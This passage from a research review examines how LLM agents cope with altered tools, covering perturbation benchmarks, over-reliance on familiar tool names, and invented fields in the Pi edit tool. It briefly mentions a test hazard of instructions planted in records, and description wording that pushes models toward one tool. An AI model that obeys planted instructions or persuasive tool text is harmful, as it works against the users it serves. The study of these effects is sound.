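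Unfamiliar tools probably account for less than the full 41 points, because these changes also make the task harder. They add a rival tool that the clean version lacks, and they often add a condition to the request, such as using the cheapest option.

Some of the answer keys may be too strict as well. The largest drops came from versions in which the correct tool had an abbreviated name. In the example Zhou and colleagues print, the user asks about a gene mutation without mentioning price or speed, yet the key accepts only `mut_type.find` and rejects `mutation_type.find`. Unless the tool descriptions give a reason to prefer one, a model could reasonably choose either.

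The scoring of failed calls is also open to dispute. A model gets credit only if it calls the right tool again after the error. That rule is reasonable for a timeout, but another of the errors is a notice that the login credentials are invalid or expired, and telling the user would arguably be better than repeating the call. Zheng and colleagues treat a denied permission as an error that an agent usually shouldn't retry. Still, the drops were similar across errors, so the credentials error can't account for the whole 29 points.

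### Why the studies seem to disagree

A reader who compares only the labels will find a contradiction. "Observation" changes are the least harmful group for Zhou and colleagues and the most harmful for Zheng and colleagues. The first team uses the word for noisy requests and reworded definitions, and the second uses it for tool outputs. The results fit together better when sorted by what actually changed:

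| What changed | Zhou and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or names, same function | "Observation": 3 points | Part of "interface": 5 points |
| Vague, distracting or contradictory request | Not tested | "Intent": 21 points |
| Similar or rival tools | "Action" and "reward": 15 and 41 points | Part of "interface": 8 points |
| Failed or unstable execution | "Transition": 29 points | "Runtime": 29 points |
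| Altered result of a successful call | Not tested | "Observation": 52 points |

Both studies found that new wording alone does little harm and that failed calls do a lot. The 29-point drop in both is partly a coincidence, because one test requires the model to make a new call and the other requires it to judge what went wrong. Rival tools lowered performance much more in the first study, where the model often had to compare their costs or speeds, than in the second, where the tools only resembled each other.

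Abstract tool descriptions should similarly be distinguished from false ones. More abstract descriptions lowered the scores of Zheng and colleagues' models by about 5 points, while false ones lowered Hunyuan-3-High's score by 21 in *AgentPerturb*. An abstract description leaves out detail but still points to the right tool, whereas a false one can steer the agent away from it. The models and task lengths also differ, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of falsehood alone.

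Agents lose an average of 22% and 26% of their clean score on the two benchmarks in *AgentPerturb*, about 28% in ToolRobustBench and about 33% in AgentRobustBench. The similarity between these averages is misleading, because each depends on which changes the researchers included and how many of each. With the same models, the loss would be much smaller on a test made up mainly of typos and much larger on one made up of damaged outputs.

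### Do larger models lose less?

Larger models may not be less brittle. Zhou and colleagues compared models within the same family and found no reliable improvement between 8 and 32 billion parameters on the two hardest groups of changes.

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Clean score | Drop with cost or speed rivals | Drop after a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool: 8 → 32 | 71.4 → 77.9 | 42.9 → 50.9 | 29.6 → 39.6 |
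| Qwen3: 8 → 14 → 32 | 67.3 → 74.9 → 75.4 | 40.9 → 46.4 → 36.6 | 29.3 → 25.0 → 37.7 |
| MUA-RL: 8 → 14 → 32 | 67.8 → 62.8 → 68.3 | 40.1 → 33.4 → 39.7 | 22.9 → 20.2 → 21.8 |

LoopTool's larger model had a better clean score but lost more points in both groups. Qwen3's largest model did better with rival tools but worse after errors. According to the study's text, the largest MUA-RL model had the smallest drops in its family, but the study's own figures show that the middle-sized model had smaller drops in both groups.

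Each drop has a margin of error of about seven points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The data rule out a large and steady benefit from size in this range, but not a small one. They don't show what happens far above 32 billion parameters.

### Do more capable models lose less?

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models lose less when conditions change. In *AgentPerturb*, models with a higher capability index tended to lose a smaller share of their score, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But on APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, though they are only one point apart on the index. A model's rank on one benchmark also barely predicted its rank on the other.

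With only ten models, a real but moderate link could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The capability scores are also rough because each is the highest published score for a model's family, sometimes at a different reasoning effort than the test used.

Lia and Dipta (2026) make a larger comparison, with more recent models, in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps, and added four hazards, separately and together. In the first, another person's message contradicts the user's request. In the second, a record contains planted instructions. The third is a request to change something in an app the task doesn't involve. In the fourth, an attempt to save a change returns an error that doesn't show whether the change was saved.

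| Model | Clean | Failed save | Contradicting message | All four hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 96.2% | 45.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 79.1% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 88.2% | 35.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 91.0% | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0% | 28.9% | 32.2% | 18.9% |

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% in clean conditions to 31.3% with all four hazards. Lia and Dipta stress that the strongest models fell furthest, with the top five losing about 47 points and the bottom five about 25. But the top five lost about 50% of their clean successes and the bottom five about 56%, so the stronger models were slightly more robust by that measure.

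The kind of hazard matters more than this overall comparison. Stronger models coped better with the failed save, the hazard closest to an ordinary tool fault, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra lost almost no successes to it. But stronger models lost a larger share of their successes to the contradicting message, partly because they encountered the hazards more often. Most tasks also had an added sentence instructing the agent to read the user's messages, so some agents may have treated a message as a legitimate update to the request.

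Together, the four hazards lowered scores by 38.2 points on average, much less than the 67.3-point sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they often make agents fail the same tasks. The combination still lowered scores more on average than any single hazard did, as in Zheng and colleagues' tests. But Claude Opus 5 passed more tasks with all four hazards than with the contradicting message alone.

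More reasoning can help. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in an environment that steers them away from the best purchase for the user. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase in 51.7% of cases at low reasoning effort and in 90.0% at high effort. At low effort, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra made it in 11.7% of cases and the still smaller Luna in 0%. Both size and reasoning made a large difference, unlike in AgentRobustBench, although resisting a sales tactic is a different skill from handling an altered tool.

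A newer model isn't always more robust than its predecessor. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on clean scientific tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 94.8%. When tasks contained a false premise, GPT-5.6's performance fell by 31.1%, a larger drop than GPT-5.5's.

More capable models seem to have the least advantage when a tool fails without any sign of a fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested agents on counting catalog records that met several conditions, while the catalog's software silently ignored or misapplied part of the query. Three GPT-5.6 models reported a wrong count in 70.2% of runs, hardly better than the 74.0% for seven open models. The agents could have exposed the fault with extra queries, for example by checking that the records with and without a certain property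 added up to the total. They could also have answered that they couldn't determine the count.

Progress is hard to judge from such different tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cites Rabanser and colleagues' finding that robustness has improved more slowly than accuracy. But their tests with tool faults and format changes left most models little room to improve.

### Results on newer models

GPT-6.1 Sol, which is newer than any model in the three main studies, handled explicit tool faults well. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026; not the ReliabilityBench author) had agents create issues and reports in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. The test harness injected faults such as rejected requests and lost responses, and it included an automatic recovery policy. With that policy, GPT-6.1 Sol completed every recoverable case for which a result was available. GPT-4o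 mini, a 2024 model, reached the correct final state in 72 of 96 runs. Extra information and advice raised that to 82, so at least ten of its failures were avoidable.

These tasks were fairly easy because the prompt supplied the exact text the agent had to enter. In an earlier experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse after detailed recovery advice than after a neutral reminder. In 17 pairs of runs, it succeeded only after the reminder, and it never succeeded only after the advice. All 17 failures occurred during bursts of server errors.

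Robot control is another, less direct test of new models. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) altered the lighting, camera position, image quality, wording of the instructions and starting pose in otherwise identical tasks. Poor image quality hurt all four models most, lowering the score by 0.77 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.26 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Argon followed instructions less well than Sol on the unaltered tasks but had a higher overall robustness score.

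GPT-6.1 Sol can therefore recover from every solvable server fault in one test and lose most of its score when an image is blurred in another. Neither test changed a tool's name or description, so they don't show how much false descriptions like the ones that misled Hunyuan-3-High would lower the newest models' scores.

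## Do agents read tool definitions or go by familiar names?

Tool descriptions influence agents' choices, but agents also favor tools whose names resemble those in their training data. A familiar name on the wrong tool can outweigh an accurate description of the right one, even in recent models. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) changed the correct tool's name but kept its description, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of wrong choices rose from 3.9% to 19.6%.

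### How training could produce a shortcut

A model chooses a tool by predicting its name token by token. In training, the request alone often makes the name predictable. Many developers call a function for sending email `send_email`, so a model that has learned to write `send_email` when asked to send email will usually be right without using the description. The description reduces the training loss only in examples where the usual name would be wrong, and if those are rare, the model gets little practice at following a description over a familiar name.

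If models take this shortcut, a model given the same request repeatedly without a list of tools should keep writing the same tool name. With a list, it should do well when the right tool has that name and badly when the tool has a different name, especially for requests where it wrote that name most consistently. Some of its wrong calls should use familiar names that aren't on the list. A model that chose by description alone might also tend to write one name when it had no list, but its accuracy wouldn't depend on whether the right tool had that name.

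### Renaming tools to suit small models

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, tested the idea in reverse, by giving tools the names a model would expect. Their method, PA-Tool, shows the model a tool's description and has it suggest a name 32 times, with some randomness. For each suggestion *s*<sub>i</sub>, PA-Tool then counts how many of the others are nearly identical:

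$$\phi(s_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[d(s_i,s_j)\le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\big]$$

Here *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, and ℓ<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest suggestion. If that length is 20 characters, names up to four edits apart count as similar. The suggestion with the highest count becomes the tool's new name. Parameters get new names the same way, and descriptions don't change.

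The count comes from research on detecting memorized test questions, where near-identical outputs are a sign that a model has seen the text before. To check that the count measures familiarity, Lee and colleagues trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool definitions. The counts rose by up to 25.8% with training.

They then tested the same four models on RoTBench's 105 requests with the original names, the benchmark's four levels of noise, and PA-Tool's names. The table shows how often each model picked the right tool on the first call.

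| Model | Original names | Slight: misspelled | Medium: reversed or random | Heavy: shuffled, or extra parameters | Union: mixed changes | PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% | 13.3% | 11.4% | 21.9% | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 47.6% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 56.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% | 47.6% | 50.5% | 62.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.1% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 68.6% |

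Qwen2.5-3B rarely picked the right tool, whichever names were used. The other three models lost 16 to 21 points when the names were misspelled, even though the descriptions were intact. In Ye and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4 did no worse with reversed or random names, so a larger model can manage with the descriptions. When PA-Tool renamed the tools, each small model got six to eleven more of the 105 requests right. PA-Tool ignores the existing names, so its result is the same at every noise level.

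If the hypothesis is right, a misleading name should do more harm than a meaningless one, but all four models did better with heavy noise than with medium noise. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because a shuffled name at least follows a familiar pattern. A simpler explanation is that RoTBench's heavy version shuffles names in only some cases. In the others, it adds a required parameter and leaves the tool's name unchanged. If the two kinds of case are equally common and the extra parameter doesn't affect the choice of tool, Llama3.1-8B would have scored about 39% with shuffled names, much closer to its 31.9% with meaningless ones.

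Lee and colleagues also used MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing among 199 tools, where they added a comparison with tool names written by two annotators with software engineering backgrounds.

| Model | Similar tools: original | Human names | PA-Tool | No tool fits: original | Human names | PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.7% | 54.6% | 50.0% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 65.8% | 64.1% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 88.2% |
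| Llama3.2-3B | 55.0% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 43.6% | 55.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61.5% | 69.3% | 70.4% | 53.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% |

The largest gain was 17 points, for Llama3.2-3B at recognizing that no tool in the list fits the request. But the human names also helped, and they helped both Qwen models more than PA-Tool did at distinguishing similar tools. Many of MetaTool's original names are brand names. For example, PA-Tool renamed `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, to `ascii_converter`. Human raters preferred PA-Tool's name in about half of all comparisons and the original in about a tenth. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from clearer names, not more familiar ones.

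Clarity doesn't explain everything, though, because one model's clear names don't always work as well for another. Llama3.1-8B distinguished similar tools almost as well with names generated by Qwen2.5-7B as with its own (69.6% against 70.4%). But at recognizing that no tool fits, its score rose from 53.5% to only 54.1% with Qwen's names, compared with 66.0% with its own.

PA-Tool mostly concerns models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the gains were generally smaller for larger models. On the first call in RoTBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 82.9% to 84.8%, while Llama3.3-70B fell from 75.2% to 74.3%. But a few gains were large, with GPT-4.1 mini improving by 12 points on MetaTool requests that need several tools and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13 points at choosing tools later in a RoTBench conversation. Better tool choices also did little to help models complete whole tasks. On τ-bench's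 retail conversations, Llama3.1-8B's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

### Renaming one tool for larger models

Qi and colleagues tested newer and larger models on about 1,000 requests, each with a list of at most ten tools. In one example, where the user wants the euro–dollar rate on a past date, they rename the right tool from `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` but keep its description. The list still contains `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`. In other versions, they reword the right tool's description or add tools with similar names that do something else. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool.

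| Model | Original | Renamed | Description reworded | Similar names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.4% | 47.5% | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 22.7% | 50.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |

Renaming harmed every model more than any other change did. The first four models ran with reasoning turned off, so the figures don't show whether reasoning would have prevented the errors.

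A second experiment measured how strong each model's habits were. Qi and colleagues removed the tool list, had the model answer each request ten times, and took the share of answers that used the most common tool name:

$$S(q)=\max_t \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[t_j=t]$$

If a model writes `send_email` in seven of its ten answers to request *q*, then *S*(*q*) is 0.7. Six open models had average scores between 0.61 and 0.78, so they strongly preferred particular tool names even with no tools to choose from.

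Qi and colleagues then sorted 300 requests into five groups, from the weakest habit to the strongest. When the right tool had the name the model expected, Llama3.1-8B chose wrongly about 5% of the time in every group. When they replaced that tool with an equivalent one that had a different name and a reworded description, the error rate was 18.3% in the group with the weakest habits and 79.0% in the one with the strongest. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the rates were 11.2% and 63.2%.

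This is the best evidence for the shortcut. The requests where the models had the strongest habits weren't harder in themselves, since the models handled them just as well when the name was familiar. Each group has only about 60 requests, and the reworded descriptions may have caused some of the errors, but neither explains such a steep and steady rise. Argument names followed the same pattern, but less strongly. Llama3.1-8B's rate of made-up argument names rose from 8.4% to 35.0% between the weakest and strongest habits.

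Further training can make a model rely more on familiar names. Fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B with Gorilla, a training method for tool use, cut its rate of wrong choices from 22.7% to 13.2% under the original names but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% under the new names.

GPT-6.1 Sol's 16-point rise in errors is much larger than the 5 points that Zheng and colleagues' models lost when tools were renamed. Part of the gap may arise because Qi and colleagues rename only the right tool, which leaves wrong tools with conventional names in the list. *Live API-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of database tools, replaced every function name with a label such as `func_12` and also made the argument names uninformative. With no familiar names left in the list, performance fell by only about 3% in a collection of 1,200 well-described tools. AgentRobustBench's results also fit this explanation, since its largest drops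 came when the right tool had an abbreviated name and a wrong tool had the full one.

### What descriptions can do

Tool descriptions affect which tools agents choose, and even wording that doesn't describe a tool's function can sway them. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool, with names that differed only in a final digit, and edited one copy's description. They ran each of 258 requests with the copies in both orders because order also affects the choice. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original.

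| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective one and urges its use whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Names Google as the developer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Makes the description longer | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claims more than 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds a usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Adopts a professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
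| Combines several of these edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Overall, ten models chose the version of a tool described as most effective in 81.8% of cases and the original version in 7.3%. The reasoning model o4-mini was the most susceptible, choosing them in 87.2% and 0% of cases respectively, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will resist such wording.

Both copies did the same job and the models had no evidence against the claims, so these choices weren't errors. GPT-4.1 still used at least one copy correctly in about 80% of cases, regardless of the edit. The experiment shows that a description can determine which tool a model chooses when the names are nearly identical, but not what happens when a name and a description conflict.

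In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared tools from different providers that could all answer the same requests. Of the features they examined, how closely the tool's description matched the request in meaning best predicted which tool a model would pick. A pure preference for familiar names would not easily explain this. But when they trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens full of one tool's name, description and parameters, the model picked that tool more often. Exposure in training can therefore create a preference, though it explained only part of the bias they measured.

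### Inside the model

Some researchers look for the choice in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier decision of whether to call a tool at all. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and averaged the difference in Qwen3-8B's hidden states. Adding this difference to a "discuss" request made the model call a tool, and subtracting it from a "write" request prevented the call. In long τ²-bench conversations, adding the same difference triggered calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have written text.

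Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt. When it contained only the instructions for formatting a call, the model tried to call a tool for almost any coding request. Adding the tool definition made the model distinguish requests to write code from requests to discuss it. Unrelated text of the same length had part of that effect, so the definition's content explains only some of the change.

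In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between tools. For each tool, they averaged a model's hidden states over two or three requests that needed it. They then used the difference between two tools' averages to push the model from one tool to the other. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this produced the intended tool name for 56% to 78% of the tool pairs.

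At the last layer, the push mostly just raised the score of the new name's first token. It couldn't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, for example, because both begin with the same token. In the middle layers of the three models that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, the push still worked after they removed the part that favored particular names. Part of the choice therefore forms before the model starts writing a name. That part may reflect the topic of the request more than the descriptions, since a separate program that read only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did.

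Qi and colleagues provide more direct evidence on names. They trained a simple classifier on a model's hidden states to detect, with about 86% accuracy, when a tool list conflicted with the model's habit. When the classifier detected a conflict, their method, EscapeGuard, increased the model's attention to the names and descriptions in the list, giving them more influence on the next token. This reduced Llama3.1-8B's rate of wrong choices after renaming from 50.4% to 8.6%. The model could evidently find the right tool from the definitions but had given them too little weight. Because EscapeGuard boosts attention to names and descriptions together, the result doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

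### When it is reasonable to go by the name

Tool names carry useful information, and an agent that ignored them would often do worse. In two other parts of *Live API-Bench*, where the tools are more generic and their descriptions harder to interpret, replacing the names with numbers reduced performance to almost zero. The agents may have lost information they needed, so this drop isn't clear evidence that they rely too heavily on names.

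A careful reader would combine both sources. If *n* stands for the names and *d* for the descriptions, and the two are independent evidence, the odds that tool *A* and not tool *B* is the right one are

$$\frac{P(A\mid n,d)}{P(B\mid n,d)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(n\mid A)}{P(n\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(d\mid A)}{P(d\mid B)}$$

If the descriptions are vague, the last ratio is close to 1 and the agent should choose by name. If *A*'s description makes clear that it only forecasts exchange rates and the user wants a past one, the last ratio should be tiny, however well *A*'s name fits. An agent that picks *A* anyway is giving the name too much weight.

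Accuracy can drop after renaming because the agent lost useful information or because it trusts names too much. A better test separates these causes by keeping the tools and descriptions fixed and comparing fitting names, meaningless names for every tool, and names swapped between tools. If an agent scores 90%, 85% and 60%, it lost 5 points without the information in the names and another 25 by following wrong names.

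Even meaningless names can mislead a model. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how agents discover what tools do, gave Claude Opus made-up words such as `mifkand` as labels. The model invented a fantasy game, with a "wardbane" and other objects that didn't exist, and solved only 24 of 40 episodes. A random string is probably safer because it doesn't look like a word from a story.

Agents sometimes call tools that aren't in the list, which no reading of the definitions could justify. After PA-Tool renamed the tools, Llama3.1-8B made 80% fewer of these errors on MetaTool and 24% fewer confusions between similar tools. A language model sorted the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the shortcut hypothesis predicts the larger drop in calls to unlisted tools.

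## Can a newer model be worse at an unfamiliar tool?

A newer model can be worse than its predecessors at calling an unfamiliar tool, even if it is better at the work the tool is for. In July 2026, Ronacher reported that two new Claude models kept adding made-up fields when they called one coding agent's edit tool, while older Claude models called it correctly. He suspects that training on a different edit tool caused the errors, but only Anthropic could check this directly. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on one set of tools and tested them on altered versions. After training, one model was worse at the altered tools than before, though most were better.

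### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

Pi is an open-source coding agent that works with models from many companies. Its edit tool takes a file path and a list of replacements, each with the text to find and the text to put in its place. A valid call that changes one setting would look like this:

```
{"path": "config.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "retries = 3", "newText": "retries = 5"}]}
```

In the failing calls, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added something after the new text:

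```
{"path": "config.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "retries = 3", "newText": "retries = 5",
            "requireUnique": true}]}
```

Pi's schema has no `requireUnique`, so Pi rejected the call and prompted the model to retry. The extra field varied between calls, and Ronacher lists more than a dozen, including `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost`, `children` and `newText2`. In the invalid calls he inspected, the old and new text were exactly correct, so the model had produced the right edit before adding an invalid field at the end of the call.

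The errors depended on what came earlier in the session. A fresh request to edit a file never produced them. He could reproduce them only with another user's recorded sessions, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written a multi-line edit. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and strict mode, Anthropic's form of constrained decoding, eliminated the errors in his runs.

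The 20% comes from a session that was already known to cause trouble, so the usual rate in Pi is probably much lower. It also counts failed calls, not failed tasks. A model that gets an error message usually corrects the call, and the user loses only some time and tokens. However, Heule and Katz, two developers of the coding tool Cursor, explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that errors stay in the model's context and make its later decisions worse.

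The comparison between generations is less precise because Ronacher doesn't say how many times he ran each older Claude model. He found the problem in none of them, and he remembers Opus 4.5 as exceptionally good at adapting to other harnesses' edit tools when it came out. OpenAI's Codex models didn't add fields either, though he had no access to version 5.6.

### How a forgiving harness could cause the errors

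Ronacher's explanation starts with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Its source code isn't public, but he looked through the compressed version that users install and found that it repairs many kinds of malformed calls, mostly silently. It accepts several names for the same argument, such as `old_str` for `old_string`. It also converts values of the wrong type, fixes broken character codes and drops fields it doesn't recognize, so an edit with an invented `requireUnique` field would go through without an error.

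He then supposes that Anthropic trains its models by RL in Claude Code or in something very similar. A malformed call could then still complete the task and earn the full reward. GRPO, the recipe that compares several attempts at one task, makes the consequence easy to calculate, although Anthropic's own recipe isn't public. Each attempt *i* gets the weight

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *R*<sub>i</sub> is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive weight makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely.

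Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times, gets a reward of 1 for each working fix, and succeeds six times. The mean reward μ is 0.75, the standard deviation σ is about 0.43, and each success gets a weight of about 0.58. If one successful attempt contained an invented field that the harness dropped, it gets the same weight, so training makes the invented field slightly more likely. If the developers instead subtracted 0.1 for the malformed call, that attempt would get about 0.38 and the clean successes about 0.61. Over many tasks, the model would learn to favor clean calls.

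This part of the hypothesis explains why the model might tolerate stray fields, but not why it would add them. For that, Ronacher points to the shape of Claude Code's edit tool, which is flat and has an optional field at the end:

```
{"file_path": "config.py",
 "old_string": "retries = 3", "new_string": "retries = 5",
 "replace_all": true}
```

A model with a lot of practice on Claude Code's tool has learned that another field sometimes follows the new text. Pi's tool doesn't allow one there. He guesses that the model starts another field out of habit and then has to make up a name, because it never learned one that goes with `oldText` and `newText`. That would explain why the names vary so much. A model that simply confused Pi's tool with Claude Code's would be more likely to write `replace_all` every time.

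If he is right, more training on Claude Code's tool strengthens the habit and makes the model worse at using Pi's. Other developers can't easily avoid the problem by copying the familiar tool, because Claude Code doesn't follow the schema Anthropic publishes for a text editor tool.

### Other explanations

The hypothesis fits the observations, but Ronacher had no way to test it, and there are other possible causes.

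One explanation is that Pi's format is harder to write. The model apparently has to produce a JSON list, with long stretches of code inside quotation marks and a special code for every line break. The invented fields come right after such a stretch, where the model must choose between closing the edit and adding a comma. He considers this the most uncertain point in the call. A list also gives the model several chances to make an error. If each edit had a 7% chance of an extra field, a call with three edits would fail about 20% of the time. But older models had to write the same format, so its difficulty better explains where the errors occur than why they are new.

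Alternatively, the model may be copying its own mistakes. If the recorded session already contained malformed calls, the model may have treated them as a pattern to continue. This could explain why a fresh request caused no errors. It would explain the difference between generations only if newer models copy more readily than older ones.

Anthropic may also have changed its server software between models. It doesn't publish how its servers encode calls or how far they restrict the tokens a model can write. Ronacher suspects that the servers already apply some basic restriction and that this contributes to the extra fields. Outsiders couldn't tell a change in that software from a change in the model. Similarly, the Codex models may have avoided the problem because of their training or because of limits on what they could write.

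The effect of removing earlier reasoning is also hard to interpret. The habit hypothesis doesn't obviously predict it, unless a history full of reasoning is more like the training sessions and so strengthens the habit.

If the model tends to add an optional field but has no name for it, adding a real optional field to Pi's schema should make most of the invented names disappear. Training the same open model twice, once in a harness that repairs malformed calls and once in a harness that rejects them, would test the effect of the repairs.

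Pi's developers addressed the symptom in a July 2026 release, in which Pi began to accept invented fields in otherwise valid edits. Pi 0.64.0, an earlier release, had already added a step that converts a model's arguments before checking them, so that sessions recorded with an older, single-edit version of the tool would still work. Invented fields no longer make users' calls fail, but the problem is also harder to notice, because a later Claude model could add a field to every edit in Pi without any being rejected. Ronacher left out Fable because he worried that Anthropic might silently pass his requests to Opus, so his evidence stops at Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

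### Edit formats and developers' own harnesses

Evidence beyond Pi also suggests that models fit the tools their developers use. Coding agents commonly edit files in one of two ways. In string replacement, which Claude Code and Pi use, the model writes the exact old text and the new text. In a patch, it writes a block of lines marked as added, removed or unchanged. OpenAI's Codex agent uses a patch tool called `apply_patch`.

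OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* strongly recommends this exact tool because the company trained the model on its format, and warns that other custom tools need more tuning and experimentation. Heule and Katz say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can each work with the other's format, but use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes when they do. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. After reading about the Pi case, Simon Willison (2026) asked whether small harnesses would now also have to offer several edit tools.

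Cursor has a related problem when a user switches models mid-conversation. The new model gets its own tools, but the history is full of the previous model's calls to different tools. Heule and Katz add instructions that tell the new model it is taking over and steer it away from tools that appear in the history but not in its own list.

These companies see far more tool calls than any academic study covers, but they publish few numbers. OpenAI says its built-in `apply_patch` tool reduces error rates by 35%, according to The Decoder. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because a built-in tool can be better than a homemade one for other reasons.

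In an independent test described in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Can Bölük, writing as _can1357 (2026), took files from React, a widely used programming library, and introduced a small bug into each. Sixteen models then tried to fix the bugs with three edit tools, in three runs of 180 tasks. With OpenAI's patch format, Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Unfamiliarity may partly explain these failures, since neither model comes from OpenAI, but patches were the worst format for nearly every model he tested, which suggests that they are also hard to write.

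The third tool, which he had just invented, shows the model each line of a file with a code of two or three characters. The model refers to lines by their codes instead of retyping them. No model could have trained on this format, yet most did at least as well with it as with string replacement. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 78.3% of the bugs with it, 5 points more than with the best alternative. Grok Code Fast 1 went from 6.7% to 68.3%, because most of its patches had been failing. An unfamiliar tool can evidently be the better choice if it requires less of the model. The new format doesn't require the model to copy the old text exactly, down to the spaces, as string replacement does.

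A developer's own harness isn't always the best for its models, either. The investor Tunguz reports tests by the company Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 61.5% of tasks in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor. Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. These results are consistent with what Cursor's developers say about edit formats, since Cursor gives both models the formats they trained on. The harnesses differ in many other ways, including their instructions and how they manage context, and any of these could explain the gap.

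### Training on one schema and testing on another

Outsiders can't retrain Claude with a different edit tool to find out whether the errors go away. Kim and colleagues could run an experiment of this kind because they did the training themselves, on two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where an agent has to clean a knife and put it in a drawer, for example. Every action is a tool call. The models trained on 3,553 tasks with one set of 13 tools, and the test used 274 other tasks and three versions of the tools:

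| Version | Number of tools | The call for going to drawer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, used in training | 13 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed | 13 | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Regrouped | 5 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The agent could do the same things in every version, and the prompt always contained the definitions of the current tools.

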